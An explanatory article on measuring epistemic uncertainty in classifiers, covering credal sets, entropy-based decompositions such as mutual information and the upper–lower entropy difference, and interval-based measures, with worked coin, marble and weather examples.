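# Entropy-based and interval-based measures of epistemic uncertainty

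## What are epistemic uncertainty and credal sets?

A classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph or a patient's record, to one of a fixed list of classes. Most classifiers return a probability for each class. A prediction of 0.5 for "malignant" and 0.5 for "benign" expresses uncertainty but does not show its source, and researchers distinguish two sources. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome and remains even when the true probabilities are known. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about what the true probabilities are, which more data or a better model could reduce. A credal set is one way to represent epistemic uncertainty. It replaces a single probability distribution with a set of distributions that are all plausible for the same case.

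Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the distinction between the two kinds of uncertainty with a coin flip and the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may be just as unsure about the word as about the coin, but a dictionary would resolve only the uncertainty about the word. In classification, the coin corresponds to a region of inputs where examples of two classes overlap, and the word corresponds to a region with no training examples.

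The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on the setting. Two diseases may look alike on one blood test but be easy to tell apart once the doctor adds a second, so uncertainty that was irreducible with one test disappears with two. Hüllermeier and Waegeman therefore treat the distinction as relative to a fixed choice of inputs, classes and candidate models. They also concede the point, often made by Bayesians, that the source of uncertainty may not matter if a system must give an answer now. It matters when the system can abstain or when someone can collect more data.

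### Two coins with the same prediction

Suppose someone has tossed one coin many thousands of times and found it fair, but nobody has ever tossed a second coin, which may favour either side by any amount. The probability of heads on the next toss of the first coin is 0.5. Symmetry suggests 0.5 for the second coin too, because no evidence favours heads over tails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes the difference as one between the balance of evidence and its weight. The evidence is equally balanced for both coins, but it has weight only for the first.

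A single distribution records the balance of the evidence but not its weight. Further tosses do not necessarily help. Suppose an estimate for the second coin starts at 0.5, and the coin then lands heads 5 times in 10, 50 times in 100 and 500 times in 1,000. The usual symmetric Bayesian estimates stay at 0.5 throughout, as Bernard (2006) points out in *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model*, even though we have learned a great deal about the coin.

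Treating the two situations alike can lead to overconfident forecasts. Halpern (2018), in *Using Sets of Probability Measures to Represent Uncertainty*, repeats an example from the philosopher Henry Kyburg. If heads has probability 0.5 and the tosses are independent, a million tosses will give between 498,000 and 502,000 heads with probability above 0.999. That forecast is sensible for the coin with the long record but far too confident for a coin that nobody has tossed.

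### Second-order distributions and credal sets

One remedy is a second-order distribution, which is a probability distribution over probability distributions. For the fair coin, it puts all its weight on the value 0.5. For the untested coin, it might spread its weight evenly over every value from 0 to 1. Both average to 0.5, so averaging removes the difference, but until then the difference affects predictions about many tosses. Under the even spread, every number of heads from zero to a million is equally likely, and the probability of Kyburg's narrow band falls from above 0.999 to about 0.004.

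Deep learning researchers usually approximate a second-order distribution with an ensemble. Its members are several models, or several random samples of one model, whose predictions for the same input are compared. *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a second-order distribution that gives every member's prediction the same weight.

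A second-order distribution adds weights, and its weakness is that someone has to choose them. Even equal weights, which seem neutral, depend on how one describes the quantity. Hüllermeier and Waegeman use the example of a cube of unknown size. If the edge is between 1 and 3 centimetres, with equal weight on every length, there is a 0.5 chance that it is under 2 centimetres. This is also the chance that the volume is under 8 cubic centimetres. If the weight is instead spread evenly over the volume, from 1 to 27 cubic centimetres, that chance drops to 0.27. The two choices contradict each other, although both are meant to express the same ignorance about the cube's size.

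A credal set is a set of probability distributions with no weights attached to them. *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty* (2026) gives a typical definition, a nonempty, closed and convex set of distributions over the classes. "Closed" means that the set includes its own boundary, and "convex" means that it includes every mixture of any two of its members. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares the set to a committee in which each distribution is one person's opinion. For the fair coin, the committee has a single member, who gives heads a probability of 0.5. For the untested coin, the members' probabilities cover the whole interval from 0 to 1.

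A credal set does not rank its distributions, so one at the very edge has the same standing as one in the middle. Hüllermeier and Waegeman report a sharper objection from the philosopher Daniel Lassiter. Complete ignorance, taken literally, would be the set of all possible prior distributions, and some of those are so extreme that no finite amount of data shifts them appreciably. A learner that begins with all of them never learns anything. A smaller set avoids this problem, but someone has to decide which distributions to exclude, and the cutoff will look somewhat arbitrary. This seems right, and it matters particularly for measurement, because any measure that depends on the size of the set also depends on where its boundary is drawn.

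### Lower and upper probabilities

The lower probability of a class is the smallest probability that any distribution in the credal set gives it, and the upper probability is the largest. Together they form the probability interval of the class. The same definitions apply to a group of classes, called an event. The lower probability of an event equals one minus the upper probability that the event does not occur. For example, if the chance of rain lies between 0.1 and 0.7, the chance of no rain lies between 0.3 and 0.9.

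With two classes, the probability of one class determines the whole distribution, so a credal set is an interval [a, b] on the line from 0 to 1. A precise prediction is a point on that line.

With three classes, each distribution is a point in a triangle whose corners each stand for certainty of one class. The probability of a class rises from 0 on the side opposite its corner to 1 at the corner. All points with the same probability of rain lie on a line parallel to the side opposite the "rain" corner, so a lower and an upper probability of rain mark out a strip across the triangle. A credal set is a region without dents or holes, and it can be as thin as a line. In Halpern's example, a bag holds 100 marbles, of which 30 are red and the other 70 are blue or yellow in an unknown mix. The probability of red is exactly 0.3, blue can be anything from 0 to 0.7, and yellow takes what is left, so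 the credal set is a line segment in the triangle.

The bounds do not always determine the set. Halpern compares two further bags of 100 marbles. We know only that the first holds at most 50 blue and at most 50 yellow marbles, and that the second holds as many blue marbles as yellow ones. Every colour, and every group of colours, has the same lower and upper probability in both cases, but the first bag's set fills half of the triangle and the second bag's set is a line. If someone draws a marble and reveals that it is not red, the probability that it is blue is exactly 0.5 for the second bag but can be anything from 0 to 1 for the first.

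### Where a credal set comes from

There is no agreed way to construct credal sets for a modern classifier, as *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (2026) notes. Two simple recipes start from an ensemble, and a small example shows both. Wang, Cuzzolin and colleagues (2025), in *Credal Wrapper of Model Averaging for Uncertainty Estimation in Classification*, imagine three predictors of tomorrow's weather:

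| Member | Rainy | Sunny | Cloudy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Second | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Third | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Lowest to highest | 0.1 to 0.7 | 0.1 to 0.6 | 0.2 to 0.7 |

The first method, called the credal wrapper, takes the minimum and maximum probability for each class, as in the last row. The credal set consists of every distribution whose probabilities lie within the three intervals and sum to one. Some authors call this a box credal set. The software library *probly* (2026) includes the same construction and applies it to ensembles of ten networks.

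The second recipe takes the convex hull of the members, which consists of the three predictions and all their mixtures. In the triangle, this hull is a smaller triangle with the three members at its corners.

The box always contains the hull, because the hull is the smallest convex set around the members and the box is also a convex set around them (Wang, Faza and colleagues, 2026, *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization*). The box can be strictly larger. For example, it includes the distribution with 0.1 for rain, 0.6 for sun and 0.3 for cloud, since each number lies within its interval. No mixture of the members produces this distribution, because only the first member gives sun as much as 0.6, and that member puts rain at 0.2. In this example, the hull covers 25 percent of the triangle of all distributions and the box covers 34 percent.

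With two classes, the hull is the interval from the smallest prediction to the largest, as *Credal and Interval Deep Evidential Classifications* (2025) explains, and the box is the same interval. With many classes, the box is easier to describe because it needs only two numbers per class. An exact description of the hull's lower probabilities may require a calculation for every possible group of classes, and the number of groups doubles with each class added. Wang, Cuzzolin and colleagues call the box the more conservative choice. It can include distributions that no member, and no mixture of members, predicted.

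Either way, the set can be no more informative than the ensemble it is built from. Adding a member never shrinks the set and often enlarges it, even though training another network does not reduce anyone's knowledge. The members usually differ only in the random numbers used to start their training. Wang, Faza and colleagues object that the spread among such members mainly measures sensitivity to those numbers, so they train each member under a different assumption about how far future data may depart from the training data.

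The imprecise Dirichlet model, which the statistician Peter Walley proposed in 1996, obtains an interval directly from counts. Suppose that a class has occurred a times in n observations. The model adds s imaginary observations and lets them fall entirely outside the class for the lower bound and entirely inside it for the upper bound, which gives the interval

[a/(n+s), (a+s)/(n+s)].

The name comes from the Dirichlet distributions, a standard family of second-order distributions. The model uses a set of them where a Bayesian would pick one. With s = 2, the interval for the untested coin is [0, 1]. Five heads in ten tosses narrow it to [0.42, 0.58], and fifty in a hundred narrow it to [0.49, 0.51]. The midpoint stays at 0.5 throughout, as the ordinary estimate did, but the interval shrinks as the number of tosses grows.

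The constant s is the number of observations needed to halve the initial gap between the bounds. Bernard mentions 1 and 2 as the suggested values and shows why extreme values fail. If s is close to zero, a single head moves both bounds on the probability of heads close to 1. If s is very large, the interval stays close to [0, 1] whatever the observations. The choice between 1 and 2 still makes a visible difference in small samples. In Walley's example, one of six marbles drawn from a bag is red, and the probability of red on the next draw lies between 0.14 and 0.29 with s = 1, or between 0.125 and 0.375 with s = 2.

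Hüllermeier, Destercke and Shaker (2022) note in *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that a decision tree faces the same task as in the coin and marble examples in each of its leaves, the groups into which it sorts its training cases. A leaf with eight training cases, six of them positive, yields the interval [0.6, 0.8] when s = 2. The calculation assumes that the true probability is the same for every case in the leaf and that future cases resemble past ones. If either assumption fails, the interval may exclude the true probability even if it is narrow.

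### Shannon entropy

Several of the measures that turn such predictions into a number rely on Shannon entropy, the standard measure of how unpredictable the outcome of a single distribution is. For a distribution p that gives class k the probability p_k, the entropy in bits is

$$H(p) = -\sum_{k} p_k \log_2 p_k ,$$

where a class with probability 0 contributes nothing. With two classes the formula gives these values:

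| Probability of one class | Probability of the other | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.722 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.469 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of zero. Entropy doesn't depend on which class has the larger share, so shares of 0.8 and 0.2 give the same value. The curve is steep near the ends and almost flat in the middle. Moving from 0 to 0.1 adds 0.469 bits, while moving from 0.4 to 0.5 adds only 0.029.

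Entropy describes one distribution at a time. In *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Quantification*, Shaker and Hüllermeier (2021) therefore use it to measure the aleatoric uncertainty of a classifier that returns a single distribution, and set its epistemic uncertainty to zero. The prediction 0.5 has an entropy of one bit for both coins, so a measure can distinguish them only by using the other distributions in the set or the spread of the members in an ensemble.

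A hospital that wants its software to pass doubtful cases to a doctor has to rank those cases, which requires reducing each credal set to a single number. If one set contains another, the larger one should have at least as much epistemic uncertainty, but most pairs of sets are not nested. The intervals [0, 0.2] and [0.4, 0.6], for example, are equally long, but the same class is more likely under every distribution in the first, while the more likely class varies within the second. Measures such as mutual information and the entropy difference compare entropies, while others use the width of the intervals, and the two approaches can rank the same cases differently.

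## How do entropy-based measures work?

Measures built on Shannon entropy fall into two families, one for second-order distributions, such as ensembles, and one for credal sets. Measures in the first family can average both the predictions and their entropies. A credal set has no weights for averaging, so measures in the second family use the highest and lowest entropy in the set.

### Total entropy and mutual information

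In an ensemble of $M$ members, $p^{(m)}$ is the prediction of member $m$ and $\bar p$ is the average of all $M$ predictions. Total entropy, $H(\bar p)$, is the entropy of this average and measures total uncertainty.

Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, explain the usual reasoning for the aleatoric part. If we knew that one particular member was right, no epistemic uncertainty would remain, only the entropy of that member's prediction. We don't know which member is right, so we average the entropies of all of them. Information theorists call this average the conditional entropy. Mutual information, the measure of epistemic uncertainty, is the rest:

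$$H(\bar p) \;=\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} H\big(p^{(m)}\big)}_{\text{conditional entropy}} \;+\; \underbrace{I}_{\text{mutual information}}$$

So far I is only a remainder. To see that it measures disagreement, replace the first factor in each term of $H(\bar p) = -\sum_k \bar p_k \log_2 \bar p_k$ with the average of the members' probabilities for class k, and then subtract the conditional entropy. The result is

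$$I = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\sum_{k} p^{(m)}_k \log_2 \frac{p^{(m)}_k}{\bar p_k}.$$

The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of member m from the average, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. Mutual information is therefore the average divergence of the members from their mean. Since the divergence is zero for identical distributions and positive otherwise, mutual information is never negative and is zero only if all members make the same prediction.

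*Credal Wrapper for Uncertainty Modelling in Sparse Geological Data* (Jeevankumar, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two members, one predicting (0.9, 0.1) and the other (0.1, 0.9). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each member's entropy is 0.47 bits, so mutual information is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. The divergence formula gives the same answer. The first member's divergence is 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5) = 0.763 − 0.232 = 0.531 bits, and the second member's is the same by symmetry. If both members had predicted (0.5, 0.5), total entropy would still be 1 bit but mutual information would be zero.

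The same calculation works for a second-order distribution, with an integral in place of the sum over members. Here are the fair coin and the untested coin, along with a third coin that has either two heads or two tails:

| Weights on the probability of heads | Total entropy | Conditional entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on 0.5 (fair coin) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 (untested coin) | 1 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
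| Half on 0, half on 1 (two heads or two tails) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Total entropy is the same in every row because it depends only on the average. Mutual information separates the fair coin from the untested one, but it is much higher for the third coin than for the untested one. The third coin scores higher because one toss reveals everything about it, whereas one toss of the untested coin reveals only a little about its probability of heads. Wimmer and colleagues count this result against mutual information because they take the even spread to represent complete ignorance and think a measure of epistemic uncertainty should be at its maximum there. Sale, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, keep this requirement in their list of desirable properties but acknowledge that it is controversial.

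### Origins in active learning

Machine learning researchers first used this decomposition to estimate how much one more observation would reveal. In active learning, a learner chooses which inputs to have labelled. In *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011) wanted the learner to pick the input whose label would, on average, most reduce its uncertainty about the model's parameters. Calculating this reduction directly is usually impractical. The model may have so many parameters that the entropy of their distribution is hard to compute, and the learner would have to update the model for each possible label of each candidate input.

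Bayes' rule offers a way round this, and *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) sets out the steps. Write θ for the parameters, x for the input and y for its unknown label. The expected drop in entropy is the average of log p(θ|x, y) − log p(θ), taken over parameters and labels. By Bayes' rule, the ratio p(θ|x, y)/p(θ) equals p(y|x, θ)/p(y|x). Substituting one for the other gives

$$\text{expected drop in entropy of } \theta \;=\; H[y \mid x] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[H[y \mid x, \theta]\big],$$

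which is total entropy minus conditional entropy. Both terms on the right are entropies of predicted labels, and the current model supplies them without any updating.

Houlsby and colleagues named the method Bayesian active learning by disagreement (BALD). It selects inputs for which the averaged prediction is uncertain but each individual parameter setting gives a confident prediction. Total entropy alone is a worse guide, because a learner that relies on it may keep selecting points near the boundary between two classes, or in noisy regions where labels remain unpredictable however many it collects.

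Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, called the two parts "aleatoric" and "epistemic". Their networks predicted numbers rather than classes, so they applied the subtraction to entropies of continuous distributions. They also compared mutual information with total entropy for choosing data in three small simulated problems, with 150 rounds of data collection and five repetitions. The score was the log-likelihood of held-out data, where higher is better. Mutual information scored higher when the amount of noise varied with the input (−1.79 against −1.92) and in a simulated control problem (1.18 against 0.57). In the third problem the scores were almost equal (−2.04 and −2.06), because total and epistemic uncertainty behaved similarly there. These results support using mutual information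 to choose data, but they don't establish that its value for a single prediction is the right amount of epistemic uncertainty.

Wimmer and colleagues point out that the purpose of mutual information changed between BALD and its use as a measure of predictive uncertainty. In BALD, it is the expected reduction in uncertainty about the parameters once the label is known. As a measure of predictive uncertainty, it is the expected reduction in uncertainty about the label once the parameters are known. The two values are equal because mutual information is symmetric.

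In deep learning, entropy-based measures are usually computed from a small ensemble. Wimmer and colleagues say that ensembles typically have five to ten networks, because training each one takes a lot of computation, and they warn that such a small sample can miss plausible but less likely distributions. The result also depends on how much weight each distribution gets. The three weather forecasts from the previous section have a total entropy of 1.580 bits and a conditional entropy of 1.228 bits, which leaves 0.352 bits of mutual information. If a fourth ensemble member repeats the first forecast exactly, mutual information falls to 0.315 bits. The credal set built from these forecasts stays the same, because the fourth member adds no new distribution.

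### Upper and lower entropy of a credal set

For a credal set Q, the upper entropy is the highest Shannon entropy of any distribution in the set, and the lower entropy is the lowest:

$$\overline{H}(Q) = \max_{p \in Q} H(p), \qquad \underline{H}(Q) = \min_{p \in Q} H(p).$$

Upper entropy measures total uncertainty, and lower entropy measures aleatoric uncertainty. The entropy difference, $\overline{H}(Q) - \underline{H}(Q)$, measures epistemic uncertainty. For the three weather forecasts, the set contains the uniform distribution, so the upper entropy is log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits. The most lopsided distributions in the set give the lower entropy, 1.157 bits, so the difference is 0.428 bits.

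With two classes there is a closed form. Let the credal set be the interval [a, b] for the probability of one class, and let h(p) be the entropy of the distribution (p, 1 − p). Because h peaks at 0.5 and falls symmetrically on either side,

$$\overline{H} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a \le 0.5 \le b,\\ \max\{h(a), h(b)\} & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases} \qquad \underline{H} = \min\{h(a), h(b)\}.$$

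Upper entropy is the entropy at the point of the interval closest to 0.5, and lower entropy is the entropy at the end farthest from 0.5. The untested coin, with the interval [0, 1], has an upper entropy of 1 bit and a lower entropy of 0, so the difference is 1 bit, the maximum. After five heads in ten tosses, the imprecise Dirichlet model gives [0.42, 0.58], and the difference drops to 0.02 bits. The decision-tree leaf with the interval [0.6, 0.8] has an upper entropy of 0.971 bits and a lower entropy of 0.722 bits, a difference of 0.249 bits.

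The entropy difference depends on both the interval's length and its position. The interval [0.8, 1] is as long as [0.6, 0.8], but its entropy difference is larger, at 0.722 bits, because the entropy curve is steeper near certainty. Abellán and Moral, who proposed the difference as a measure of imprecision, consider this its main advantage. They think a measure should reflect both how imprecise the set is and where it lies relative to the uniform distribution.

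### Calculating upper entropy

Finding the highest entropy takes more work with three or more classes. If the credal set consists of all distributions that keep each class's probability within a given interval, a procedure called water-filling finds the maximum. The procedure works because entropy rises whenever a little probability moves from a more likely class to a less likely one, so the distribution with the highest entropy is the most even one that the intervals allow.

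*Entropy Gap as a Measure of Epistemic Caution in Credal Sets* (Benítez, Mantas and Abellán, 2026) describes an algorithm that starts every class at its lower bound and calculates the probability left to distribute. It then raises the smallest values together until one reaches its upper bound, they equal the next smallest value, or no probability remains. It repeats this step until the values sum to one.

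Suppose three classes have the intervals [0.5, 0.7], [0.1, 0.3] and [0.1, 0.3]. The lower bounds are (0.5, 0.1, 0.1), which leaves 0.3 to distribute. The second and third classes have the lowest probabilities, so the procedure raises them together. Each could rise by 0.2 before reaching its upper bound and by 0.4 before equalling the first class, but splitting the remaining 0.3 between them gives only 0.15 each. The procedure stops at (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), whose entropy is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5 bits.

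Jeevankumar and colleagues prove that an equivalent rule is to give every class the same probability t, unless its interval requires a higher or lower value. In the example, t is 0.25, and only the first class, whose lower bound is 0.5, has a different probability. A computer can find t by trial and error, raising it when the probabilities sum to less than one and lowering it when they sum to more.

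Upper entropy is also the smallest worst-case expected loss that a forecaster can guarantee when the loss is −log₂ q, where q is the probability the forecaster gave to the class that occurs. If the forecast is the resulting distribution, (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), the loss is 1 bit if the first class occurs and 2 bits otherwise. Since the first class has a probability of at least 0.5 under every distribution in the set, the expected loss is at most 1.5 bits. No other forecast guarantees less, because (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) may be the true distribution, and every other forecast would then have a higher expected loss. *Upper Entropy for 2-Monotone Lower Probabilities* (Vu, Destercke and Pichon, 2026) cites the general result, which goes back to Walley.

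Vu and colleagues developed faster algorithms. For probability intervals, the running time of an earlier method from 2003 grows with the square of the number of classes. Their algorithm combines repeated halving with Newton's method to search for the level t, and its running time grows only slightly faster than the number of classes. On random intervals for ten million classes, it took about 0.3 seconds, compared with 13 to 25 seconds for the earlier method. Both methods are fast with a thousand classes.

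The advance is more significant for credal sets that intervals on single classes cannot describe. Vu and colleagues study lower probabilities that are 2-monotone, meaning that the lower probabilities of two events A and B never add up to more than those of "A or B" and "A and B" combined. Sets built from probability intervals meet this condition, as do several other common kinds. An algorithm from 2006 finds the event with the highest lower probability per class, spreads that probability evenly over the event's classes, and repeats this on the remaining classes. In the example above, the first class alone has the highest value, 0.5, and the other two share the remaining 0.5. However, the number of events doubles with each added class, and researchers had described the problem as difficult.

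Vu and colleagues show that finding the best event reduces to a well-studied optimisation problem, which can be solved without checking every event. The number of steps grows only as a power of the number of classes. That power can still be high, so for very large problems they recommend an approximation with a bound on its error. In their tests, they ran it until the relative error was below 0.1 percent.

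### Calculating lower entropy

Lower entropy is the harder half of the difference. Entropy is a concave function, which means that a mixture of two distributions has at least the average of their entropies. The lowest entropy in a credal set with straight edges therefore always occurs at one of its corners. For the intervals [0.5, 0.7], [0.1, 0.3] and [0.1, 0.3], the set is a hexagon. Its six corners come in pairs that differ only by swapping the last two classes:

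| Corner | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 1.485 |
| (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | 1.295 |
| (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | 1.157 |

Lower entropy is 1.157 bits, and the entropy difference is 1.5 − 1.157 = 0.343 bits.

Checking every corner soon becomes impractical because the number of corners rises steeply with the number of classes. If ten classes each have the interval [0, 0.2], any five can take 0.2 each, which gives 252 corners. Abellán and Moral devised a branch-and-bound algorithm for 2-monotone lower probabilities, which finds the exact minimum while discarding groups of candidates that cannot contain it. Jeevankumar and colleagues use a faster greedy method that is exact with two classes but approximate with more, so published values of the entropy difference may contain some error from the calculation itself.

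The convex hull of an ensemble avoids this difficulty because all its corners are members of the ensemble. Its lower entropy is therefore the lowest entropy of any member.

### Axioms for measures on credal sets

Nothing so far shows that the highest entropy is the right measure of total uncertainty. The usual argument for it is axiomatic. Researchers list properties that a good measure should have and check which candidates have them. Hüllermeier and colleagues give six axioms from this literature and report that upper entropy satisfies them all. The reasons are short:

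| Axiom | Requirement | Why upper entropy satisfies it |
|---|---|---|
| Range | Values run from zero to a fixed maximum, such as log₂ K for K classes, which the set of all distributions attains | The uniform distribution has entropy log₂ K, and no distribution has more |
| Continuity | A small change in the set changes the value only slightly | Entropy is itself continuous |
| Monotonicity | Enlarging a set never lowers the value | The larger set still contains the distribution that gave the old maximum |
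| Probability consistency | For a single distribution, the value is its Shannon entropy | The maximum over one distribution is that distribution's entropy |
| Subadditivity | The value for two outcomes together is at most the sum of their separate values | Shannon entropy has this property for every joint distribution |
| Additivity | The two sides are equal if the outcomes are independent | Entropies of independent outcomes add up |

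In *Axioms for uncertainty measures on belief functions and credal sets*, Bronevich and Klir (2008) also require a measure to agree with the Hartley measure when we know only that the outcome belongs to a certain group. The Hartley measure is the logarithm of the number of possibilities. For a group of four classes, both the Hartley measure and upper entropy give 2 bits.

The range axiom is open to challenge. If the maximum is log₂ K, the set of all distributions, which represents complete ignorance, can score no higher than the uniform distribution alone. Under upper entropy, the two score the same. Abellán and Moral noted in earlier work that anyone who considers ignorance more uncertain than a uniform distribution needs a wider range. Hüllermeier and colleagues call upper entropy's failure to distinguish the two an obvious defect. They also doubt that additivity matters much in machine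 learning, where the task is usually to predict one outcome for one input.

Lower entropy fails the monotonicity axiom. For a coin, it falls from 1 bit to 0 when the set grows from the fair distribution alone to all distributions, with the probability of heads anywhere in [0, 1]. The entropy difference satisfies monotonicity because enlarging a set cannot lower the upper entropy or raise the lower entropy. For a single distribution, the difference is zero, as one would want from a measure of epistemic uncertainty, rather than the Shannon entropy.

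The entropy difference is not subadditive, meaning that its value for a pair can exceed the sum of the separate values. Suppose two coins are both known to be fair but may be linked in an unknown way, so that they might always match, never match or be independent. Each coin alone has an entropy difference of zero. For the pair, entropy ranges from 1 bit if the coins always match to 2 bits if they are independent, so the difference is 1 bit. This does not seem to be a flaw in the measure, since the missing knowledge is about the link between the coins. Abellán and Moral concluded that subadditivity is not a reasonable requirement for measures of imprecision on general credal sets.

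### Why the epistemic part is a difference

In the literature on imprecise probabilities, "conflict" corresponds roughly to aleatoric uncertainty and "non-specificity" to epistemic uncertainty. Bronevich and Rozenberg (2021), in *Generalized Hartley Measures on Credal Sets*, distinguish measures of conflict, non-specificity and total uncertainty.

Researchers tried to find good measures of non-specificity and conflict and add the two. According to Hüllermeier and colleagues, they succeeded only for non-specificity. The generalized Hartley measure, which averages the logarithm of the number of classes left open, has the properties they wanted. Every attempt to extend Shannon entropy into a measure of conflict violated some important requirement. Upper entropy was well supported as a measure of total uncertainty, which suggested starting with the total and subtracting a measure of one part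 to get the other.

In 2006 Joaquín Abellán, George Klir and Serafín Moral proposed two ways to split upper entropy into epistemic and aleatoric parts. One takes the generalized Hartley measure as the epistemic part and subtracts it from upper entropy to get the aleatoric part. The other takes lower entropy as the aleatoric part, so the epistemic part is the difference between upper and lower entropy. Lower entropy is a plausible choice because at least that much randomness remains whichever distribution in the set is the true one.

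A part obtained by subtraction may not satisfy the axioms itself. Klir thought this acceptable as long as the total satisfied them. *Measures of uncertainty for imprecise probabilities* (Bronevich and Klir, 2010) later set out a system of axioms meant to cover the total and the various ways of splitting it.

Benítez and colleagues define an entropy gap, which is upper entropy minus the entropy of the observed frequencies rather than minus lower entropy. It measures how much uncertainty the credal set adds to the raw data. In the decision-tree leaf, the observed frequency of 0.75 has an entropy of 0.811 bits and upper entropy is 0.971 bits, so the gap is 0.160 bits, compared with an entropy difference of 0.249 bits. Because the gap requires a reference distribution, it can be computed from counts but not from a credal set alone.

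Hüllermeier and colleagues object to the additive scheme itself. For the untested coin, total and epistemic uncertainty both reach their maximum of 1 bit, which forces the aleatoric part to zero. But someone who knows nothing about a coin has no reason to think its tosses are deterministic. Hüllermeier and colleagues therefore prefer to treat lower entropy as a lower bound on aleatoric uncertainty, and suggest reporting the whole range from lower to upper entropy. Under this interpretation, the entropy difference, which is the length of that range, measures uncertainty about how random the outcome is, whereas the generalized Hartley measure concerns uncertainty about the probabilities.

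## How do measures based on probability intervals work?

A more direct way to measure epistemic uncertainty is by the size of the credal set. With two classes, the set is an interval [a, b] for the probability of one class, and the only obvious measure of its size is the width, b − a. The intervals [0.6, 0.8] and [0.8, 1] both have a width of 0.2, although their entropy differences are 0.249 and 0.722 bits.

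Under the imprecise Dirichlet model, the width of the interval after n observations is s/(n + s), so it depends only on how many observations there are, not on what they were. With s = 2, any ten tosses of a coin give a width of 0.17 and any hundred give 0.02.

### From dominance to total uncertainty

Width alone does not show whether a classifier has good grounds for choosing one class over the other. Hüllermeier and colleagues therefore made it one part of a measure of total uncertainty. They started from a score that Antonucci, Corani and Gabaglio had used for active learning in 2012. One class dominates another if it is more probable under every distribution in the credal set. The degree to which class y dominates class y′ is the smallest ratio of their probabilities:

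$$\gamma(y, y') = \min_{q \in Q} \frac{q(y)}{q(y')}.$$

A value above 1 means that y dominates y′. If the positive class has a probability between a and b, the ratio of positive to negative is smallest at a, where it equals a/(1 − a). The ratio of negative to positive is smallest at b, where it equals (1 − b)/b. A case is uncertain if neither class clearly dominates, so the score is the larger of the two values:

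$$u = \max\left(\frac{a}{1-a},\ \frac{1-b}{b}\right).$$

This score has no upper limit, and it rises with certainty instead of uncertainty. Replacing u with 1/(1 + u) solves both problems. The first ratio then becomes 1 − a and the second becomes b. Since a larger u now gives a smaller result, the maximum turns into a minimum, min(1 − a, b), which splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{\min(1-a,\, b)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\min(a,\, 1-b)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{(b-a)}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

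To check the equation, suppose that b is at most 1 − a. The total is then b and the aleatoric part is a, which leaves b − a. The other case is its mirror image. Some familiar intervals give these values:

| Case | Interval | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | [0.5, 0.5] | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Decision-tree leaf | [0.6, 0.8] | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Same width, closer to certainty | [0.8, 1] | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
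| Untested coin | [0, 1] | 1 | 0 | 1 |

All three quantities can be read as probabilities of error. A classifier that answers "positive" is wrong with probability at most 1 − a, and one that answers "negative" is wrong with probability at most b. Total uncertainty is the smaller of these bounds, the lowest error probability that a fixed answer can guarantee. The aleatoric part is the error probability of the best answer under the most favourable distribution in the set. The width is the difference between the two. A total below 0.5 means one class dominates, as in the decision-tree leaf, and a total above 0.5 means the set contains distributions favouring each class.

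### The axioms behind the total

Hüllermeier and colleagues prove that min(1 − a, b) is the only measure on intervals that satisfies six axioms:

| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Complete certainty | [0, 0] and [1, 1] score 0 |
| Complete uncertainty | [0, 1] scores 1 |
| Symmetry | Swapping the two classes changes nothing |
| Isometry | Widening an interval by a given amount has the same effect wherever the interval lies |
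| Shift-invariance | Moving a precise probability a given distance towards 0.5 has the same effect wherever it starts |
| Equal importance | A shift and a widening of the same size have the same effect |

By symmetry, the proof can be limited to intervals whose midpoint μ is at most 0.5. Isometry makes the measure linear in δ, where δ is half the interval's width. Shift-invariance makes it linear in μ, and complete certainty rules out a constant term. The measure must therefore be cμ + c′δ for some numbers c and c′. For [0, 1], both μ and δ are 0.5, so complete uncertainty requires c + c′ = 2. Equal importance requires c = c′, so both are 1, and the measure is μ + δ, which is b.

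The theorem justifies the measure of total uncertainty but not its division into epistemic and aleatoric parts. Hüllermeier and colleagues use b − a for the epistemic part because it is a natural measure of imprecision and equals the generalized Hartley measure when there are two classes.

Aleatoric uncertainty therefore cannot exceed 1/2, even though epistemic uncertainty can reach 1. A coin known to be fair has only half the total uncertainty of an untested coin. Hüllermeier and colleagues find this sensible as a description of knowledge but less convincing for prediction, where a uniform distribution is already a kind of worst case. They explain the asymmetry by noting that someone who doesn't know the probabilities must also allow for randomness, which can be present even when the probabilities are known exactly.

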